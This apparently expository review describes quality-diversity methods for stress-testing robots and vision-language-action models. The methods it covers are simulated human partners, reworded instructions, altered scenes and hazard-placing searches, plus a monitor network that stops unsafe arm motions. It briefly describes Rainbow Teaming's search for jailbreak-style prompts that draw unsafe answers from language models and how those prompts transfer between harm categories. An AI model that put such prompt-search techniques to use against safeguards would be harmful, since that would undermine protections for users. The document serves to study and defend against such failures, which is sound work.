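An archive does not show how often a robot will fail in use. Bhatt and colleagues describe the failures as rare in practice but do not estimate a rate. Counting the failures in a grid would not provide one, because the search is designed to fill cells for unusual people and rooms and to keep the worst case in each. Even if half the cells hold a timeout, the robot might fail in only one use out of ten thousand.

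To estimate a failure rate, a developer needs a probability distribution over scenarios that describes how people arrange their kitchens and how often they forget the water. The simplest method is to draw scenarios from that distribution and count failures. If a failure occurs once in a thousand uses, it takes about 100,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate. *Importance sampling* needs fewer runs because it tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight. If people forget the water 1% of the time in real life and 50% of the time in the test, each resulting accident counts as one fiftieth of an accident. The random baseline in Nikolaidis's experiments places the bottles anywhere on the table with equal probability, which no household does, so it doesn't estimate a real failure rate.

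The archive gives developers examples they can replay and explain, and shows where failures begin. It could also help them estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If they knew how often each cell's combination of measures occurred in homes, they could add up the probabilities of the cells with failures. The bound would hold only if the search had missed no cell in which the robot can fail. It could also be very loose, because a single failure marks a whole cell. In the joystick study, a cell for bottles ten centimeters apart covers both bottles side by side and bottles one behind the other, even if the robot fails in only one of those arrangements.

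It is hard to know whether a search has missed any failures. The 2024 review reports that no joystick run timed out once the bottles were farther apart than a certain distance. Bhatt and colleagues report that their surrogate methods found failures with nearly perfect users and widely separated bottles, where MAP-Elites had found none. They may be counting slow runs as failures, which would reconcile the two accounts. Still, anyone relying on the MAP-Elites archive would have thought those conditions safer than they were, because a cell without a failure may only mean that the search didn't find one.

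The choice of measures affects the result in the same way. Bhatt and colleagues chose the probability of a wrong guess as a measure so that the search would also look for delays in which the robot had guessed correctly, which is how they found the problem with the joint limits. The joystick study had no measure for whether one bottle stood behind the other. The search still found the study's most surprising failure, because bottles that are close together are sometimes in line, but the archive could not show how much the alignment mattered. Fontaine and Nikolaidis proposed making alignment a measure in a later test.

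### Larger scenes and more measures

Each added measure multiplies the number of cells in the archive. The joystick archive had 25 divisions for distance and 100 for variation in the person's path, making 2,500 cells. With ten divisions per measure, six measures would make a million cells and sixteen would make ten quadrillion. A developer can fix the number of cells and spread them evenly, but each cell then becomes so large that small changes to a scenario rarely lead out of it. Nikolaidis lists this problem among the limits of his framework, along with the computing time the search needs. The time CMA-ES takes grows with the square of the number of scenario parameters, so a scene with ten times as many takes about a hundred times as long. Simplified versions are much faster and, in many tests, perform nearly as well.

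Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, respond to the problem of archive size by doing without a grid. They treat each solution as a lamp whose brightness is its score and whose light fades with distance in the space of measures, and they try to light the whole space. Their algorithm approximates this by maximizing

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) · exp(−dᵢⱼ²/γ²),

where the second sum runs over all pairs, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two solutions' measures and γ sets how far apart they should be. Two solutions that each score 10 and have identical measures are together worth 20 − 10 = 10, no more than one alone. At a distance of γ they are worth 16.3, and far apart nearly the full 20.

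Two of the group's older methods did slightly better than the new algorithm on a mathematical test problem with 4 measures. With 16 measures, the new algorithm had the highest average score, although its lead over one older method on the usual total was not statistically significant. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested it on that problem and on generating images, not on robots. It needs gradients for the objective and the measures, which a robot simulator does not normally supply. The 2023 surrogate model supplies approximate gradients, so combining the two seems possible, but errors in the model's predictions would then matter more.

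### How realistic are the simulated people?

The best evidence on this comes from *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a study in which people were free to act as they liked. The researchers generated kitchens for a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks make and deliver soup. They trained a generative model on kitchens that people had designed and searched its inputs with CMA-ME. They then repaired the results by adding missing pots and opening blocked paths. The search found a case the programmers had overlooked, in which the simulated person picks up an onion just as the robot fills the only pot, then goes to the pot and waits there, blocking the robot.

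Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play online with the robot in 12 of the kitchens. As the simulations had predicted, the player and the robot divided the work less evenly in some kitchens than in others on two of three measures, and they moved at the same time more often in the kitchens chosen for good coordination. The simulations wrongly predicted that the pair would get stuck much longer in some kitchens. Real players stepped aside for the robot, which the simulated person could not do because it did not react to the robot.

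They also tested how much the results depended on that model by making the simulated person act at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, the rank correlation between the kitchens' original and new values fell to 0.39–0.76, depending on the measure. With 50%, it was 0.08–0.46. A kitchen's place in the archive therefore depends a good deal on the particular model of a person used, which makes it less informative about people in general.

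Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the simulated person's speed and rationality, within limits that kept the person from becoming unrealistically slow or irrational. The search found broadly the same kinds of failure as before. Making simulated people more erratic does not in itself make them more realistic, because none of them learns what the robot can do, loses trust in it or decides to give way.

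Nikolaidis's earlier models describe people who do these things. When he discusses making simulated people more realistic in the 2024 review, he cites his 2017 summary of the adaptation work and proposes searching over compact representations of human behavior learned from data. A person's adaptability would be one possible variable to search over. The search could show, for example, whether a robot that works well with people who give way gets stuck with people who don't.

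## Testing and retraining robots run by large models, 2025 and 2026

The simulated people in Nikolaidis's tests up to 2023 followed fixed programs and could not talk. In 2025 his group tried replacing those programs with large language models. In *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language-model agents run a simulated steakhouse. Each agent receives a description of the kitchen, a short history of recent actions and messages, and a personality written in plain English. It replies with its next task, such as picking up a plate, and sometimes a message to its partner.

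Their method, PLAN-QD, searches over the personalities. A second language model rewrites a stored pair of personalities to push the team in a random direction, for example toward cleaning more plates. The objective is the team's reward, and the measures are the differences between the two cooks in meat grilled, onions chopped and dishes served. The archive therefore holds varied teams that work well, unlike the earlier archives, which held failures.

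For comparison, 54 people played the same game in pairs, some talking over Zoom and others unable to communicate. Srikanth and colleagues looked at how talking changed four features of teamwork in four kitchens. In 12 of the 16 cases, talking had the same direction of effect on language-model teams as on human teams, while guessing would match 8 on average (p = 0.038). This evidence is weaker than it looks because talking had no statistically significant effect on people's scores within any one kitchen, so some of the directions the agents matched may have been due to chance. The 16 cases also come from the same few teams, but the test treats them as independent.

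Unlike the simulated cook of 2021, these agents respond to their partner, but each agent's personality stays fixed for the whole game. Srikanth and colleagues asked the human players about trust but did not give the agents a trust level that could change. No published test from Nikolaidis's group appears to simulate a person whose trust in a robot, or willingness to adapt to it, changes during the task, even though the group could use the equations for trust from its 2018 model.

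The steakhouse also had no robot. The group's follow-up, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction via a Population of Synthetic Human-like Teams*, proposes using the agents to test and train robots, and adding personality traits and negotiation. Training may be harder than testing. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used CMA-MAE to build a more varied set of simulated partners for a similar kitchen game, but agents that trained with them coordinated no better with new partners.

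### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks, each labeled with an instruction. The same model can then open a drawer or pick up a can, depending on the instruction.

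A robot run by a VLA model is harder to diagnose than the arm in the joystick test. When that arm stopped at the wrong bottle, Fontaine and Nikolaidis could read its cost function, find the term responsible and remove it. A VLA model has billions of parameters and no such term. It may also fail because of details irrelevant to the task, such as the position of a lamp or the choice of a synonym.

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, tested how the wording of an instruction affects a robot's performance. Red-teaming means searching for inputs or conditions that make a system fail, in order to fix it. The team's program shows a picture of the scene to another model, which writes new instructions for the same task. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, picked up a Coke can in 76% of simulated trials with the standard instruction and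 in 30.8% with the new ones. Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wordings that failed.

The training data probably explain much of this. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has only one instruction per task, so a model trained on it isn't exposed to paraphrases. The instructions may not even be necessary. In one group of LIBERO tasks, each starting scene is used for only one task, and Nikolaidis's group found that VLA models could solve those tasks from the images alone.

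The group's tests of VLA models leave out most of the human behavior that the earlier tests varied. The robot works alone, and the person's only input is one written sentence.

### Varying the instruction

Other researchers had already used quality diversity to search for prompts that draw unsafe answers from language models. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, adapts MAP-Elites to this search, with an archive organized by features such as the type of risk and the style of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that stored prompts make good starting points because one that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for hacking.

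*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) brought this approach to robots. Its method, Q-DIG, has an archive of eight cells, one for each style of wording. Five styles come from Karnik and colleagues: step-by-step instructions, uncommon vocabulary, phrasing that suits a human listener, needless adverbs and unnecessary detail about how to act. Srikanth and colleagues added long-winded phrasing, slang and references to senses the robot may lack.

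The search picks a stored instruction and a target style. Given these and an image of the starting scene, a vision-language model writes five sets of ten new instructions in that style, and the program keeps the most varied set. The robot attempts the task several times with each instruction. A language model judges each instruction's actual style, and the instruction competes for that style's cell.

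Each instruction is scored as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the robot succeeds. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this objective over the failure rate because an instruction on which the robot always fails may no longer describe the task.

Q-DIG filled 97% of the style cells on LIBERO, compared with 36% for plain rephrasing by a language model and 33% for Embodied Red Teaming. This is unsurprising because only Q-DIG targeted those styles. A study with 40 people gives better evidence that the instructions are realistic. Participants saw pictures from before and after a task, then ranked one instruction from each method by how human it sounded. Q-DIG's average rank was 1.67, ahead of rephrasing at 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming at 2.24. When people rated each instruction separately,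 Q-DIG's lead over rephrasing was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own instructions, and running the robot on those would test more directly how it copes with real users.

### Retraining on the new wordings

To retrain a model, Srikanth and colleagues replaced some of the labels in its existing demonstrations with generated instructions, which requires no new recordings. They used eight generated instructions per task, held back two for testing, and did the same with the two rival methods. The table gives success rates on ten LIBERO tasks, averaged across the original instruction and six that the models had not trained on, two from each method.

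| Model | Original instructions only | Rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Retraining with Q-DIG's instructions helped all three models, but it worked best only for NVIDIA's GR00T, whose success rate with the original instructions fell from 77.0% to 64.8%. Embodied Red Teaming did better for OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA. For Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the three methods performed about equally well.

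Training on rephrased instructions made OpenVLA-OFT much worse, even on the original instructions. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that rephrasing without an image of the scene adds variations irrelevant to the robot's weaknesses. But rephrasing helped the other two models, and it did best in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, where OpenVLA-OFT's success on unseen instructions rose from 37.0% to 60.5% with rephrasing, 54.3% with Embodied Red Teaming and 52.2% with Q-DIG. Q-DIG does best there only if one excludes a drawer-opening task that the original model could barely do. The results are stronger evidence for training on more varied wording than for Q-DIG's way of finding it.

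Srikanth and colleagues also tried four of the generated instructions on a real arm that had learned to push a Coke can. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, lists the wordings. The arm succeeded 9 times out of 10 with the original instruction. It never succeeded when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", though it had succeeded 4 times out of 10 in simulation. With the other three instructions, it succeeded 8, 5 and 10 times in reality and 7, 4 and 10 times in simulation, so the simulator was a fair guide to which wordings would cause failures.

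After retraining, the arm succeeded 7 times out of 10 with the "beverage container" instruction, which it had not trained on. The change is too large to attribute to luck. With a second unseen instruction, successes rose from 8 to 9, which could easily be chance.

### Varying the scene

Zhao and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and change the surroundings. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera, and light, the angle of the camera, and the colors of the table and reflections. A repair step preserves the meaning of the instruction. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two apart, the repair step moves them back together.

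Q-DEG derives its measures automatically. It records the activity inside the VLA model at the start of each run, compresses it from a thousand or more numbers to two, and uses those two as the axes of the archive. Scenes that produce different activity in the model therefore go into different cells, and nobody has to pick measures before knowing what the failures are. However, the axes have no everyday meaning, so a developer cannot use them to read off the distance at which the robot starts to fail. The two numbers also keep only about half of the variation, a loss that Zhao and colleagues think Soft QD could avoid.

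The robot attempts each scene four times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the program saves the shortest successful run. The model later trains on these runs and some of its original data, with no new human demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models, with a budget of 3,200 runs. They compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the default scene and with CMA-ES, which searches only for failures. They set aside a fifth of each method's difficult scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG.

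| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Set aside by random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Set aside by CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Set aside by Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

The largest gain, from 38.03% to 81.81% for π0.5, is on scenes from the same search that produced the training data. On the scenes CMA-ES found, π0.5 improved by only three points. OpenVLA-OFT improved substantially on all three sets of difficult scenes, which is the best evidence that the benefit extends to scenes produced by other methods. π0-FAST improved clearly only on the randomly changed scenes.

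On average over the four rows, Q-DEG beat the other two methods for every model, though its lead over CMA-ES for π0.5 was only 1.7 points. Retraining π0-FAST on scenes from either of the other methods made its average performance worse.

Zhao and colleagues describe the losses on the default tasks as minor, but π0-FAST's failure rate on them more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.4%. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will meet difficult scenes. If it meets only default scenes and difficult scenes like those Q-DEG set aside, retraining reduces total failures when the difficult ones make up more than about 6% of scenes for π0.5 and about 85% for π0-FAST.

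The real-robot test used π0.5 on two tasks, reaching for a bowl at the center of a table and reaching for one next to a plate. Each model had 20 trials per task. All the retraining was done in simulation, and the comparison model got the same amount of extra training on its original demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues report that the Q-DEG model reached the right bowl more consistently, while the others often drifted to the same wrong spots. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl, so the results show better aim but are little evidence of how well the robot lifts or carries.

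### The failures that score zero

Both methods favor cases in which the robot sometimes succeeds. Under Q-DIG's formula, an instruction that fails nine times in ten scores the same as one that fails once in ten. Q-DEG uses the observed failure rate, except that a scene scores zero if all four attempts fail. A scene with a true failure rate of 90% therefore has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of scoring zero.

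More generally, a scene with a true failure rate of q gets an average score of q − q⁴. This average peaks when the robot fails about 63% of the time and falls at higher failure rates. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time averages 0.24, about the same as one in which it fails 25% of the time.

This makes sense when the aim is retraining, because a scene with no successful run gives the model nothing to copy. The task may also be impossible in such a scene, for example because the bowl is out of reach or hidden from the camera. One successful run proves that the robot can do the task.

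The rule gives a score of zero to scenes where the robot always fails, so as a safety test it leaves out cases that matter most. The kitchen accident in Nikolaidis's review would score zero, because an arm that cannot hold a full pot at that distance will drop it every time. Such cases are not rare for these models. When Zhao and colleagues sampled scenes evenly across the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that 3,200 runs produced no scene with mixed results. A developer deciding whether to install that robot would want to know this first. Keeping a separate list of the scenes that always fail would require no extra runs, and a person could then sort the impossible scenes from the dangerous ones.

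### Failing the task and doing harm

Q-DIG and Q-DEG both measure whether the robot completes its task. They would count a robot as successful if it delivered a bowl but knocked a glass onto the floor on the way, and would count a harmless stop short of the bowl as a failure. Karnik and colleagues criticize standard tests for overlooking the difference between failing a task and causing harm. They show examples of robots pushing objects off a table, in one case after the harmless instruction to rotate a block and keep it in place. These examples are only illustrations, and their search looks for task failures, as Q-DIG and Q-DEG do.

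*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for harm by adding one hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene, where the arm normally passes, grasps or wobbles. If nothing bad happens, the program moves the object about a centimeter closer to the arm's path and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same, and the task remains possible. The four groups of hazards are damage to belongings, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings.

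Across six VLA models, the robot behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of simulated runs. The highest rate was for π0.5, which also completed 62.1% of its tasks in the same scenes. More than half of its runs must therefore have been both successful and unsafe, and a test that counts only task failures would have recorded those runs as passes. The program arranged these scenes to cause harm, so the percentages don't indicate how often harm would occur in a home. Zhang and colleagues also tested real robots, putting a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, and the robots grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

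More capable models were often less safe in these tests. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original OpenVLA, but it behaved unsafely in 90.5% of the hazardous runs, compared with 64.9% for the original. One likely reason is that a robot can pick up a knife only if it is capable enough to reach it.

Retraining a robot to succeed more often does not by itself make it safer. Q-DEG trains the model on its shortest successful run in each scene, without checking what else the arm touched along the way. If the quickest route to the bowl brushes past a glass, the model learns that route. Zhang and colleagues leave the robot's model unchanged and train a small second network on safe and unsafe runs to monitor the model's internal activity and stop the arm when it predicts harm. On tasks the network had trained on, it cut unsafe runs from 90.9% to 31.4%, while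 success on ordinary tasks fell by about four points. On new tasks, it cut unsafe runs from 98.3% to 46.7%, while success fell by ten points.
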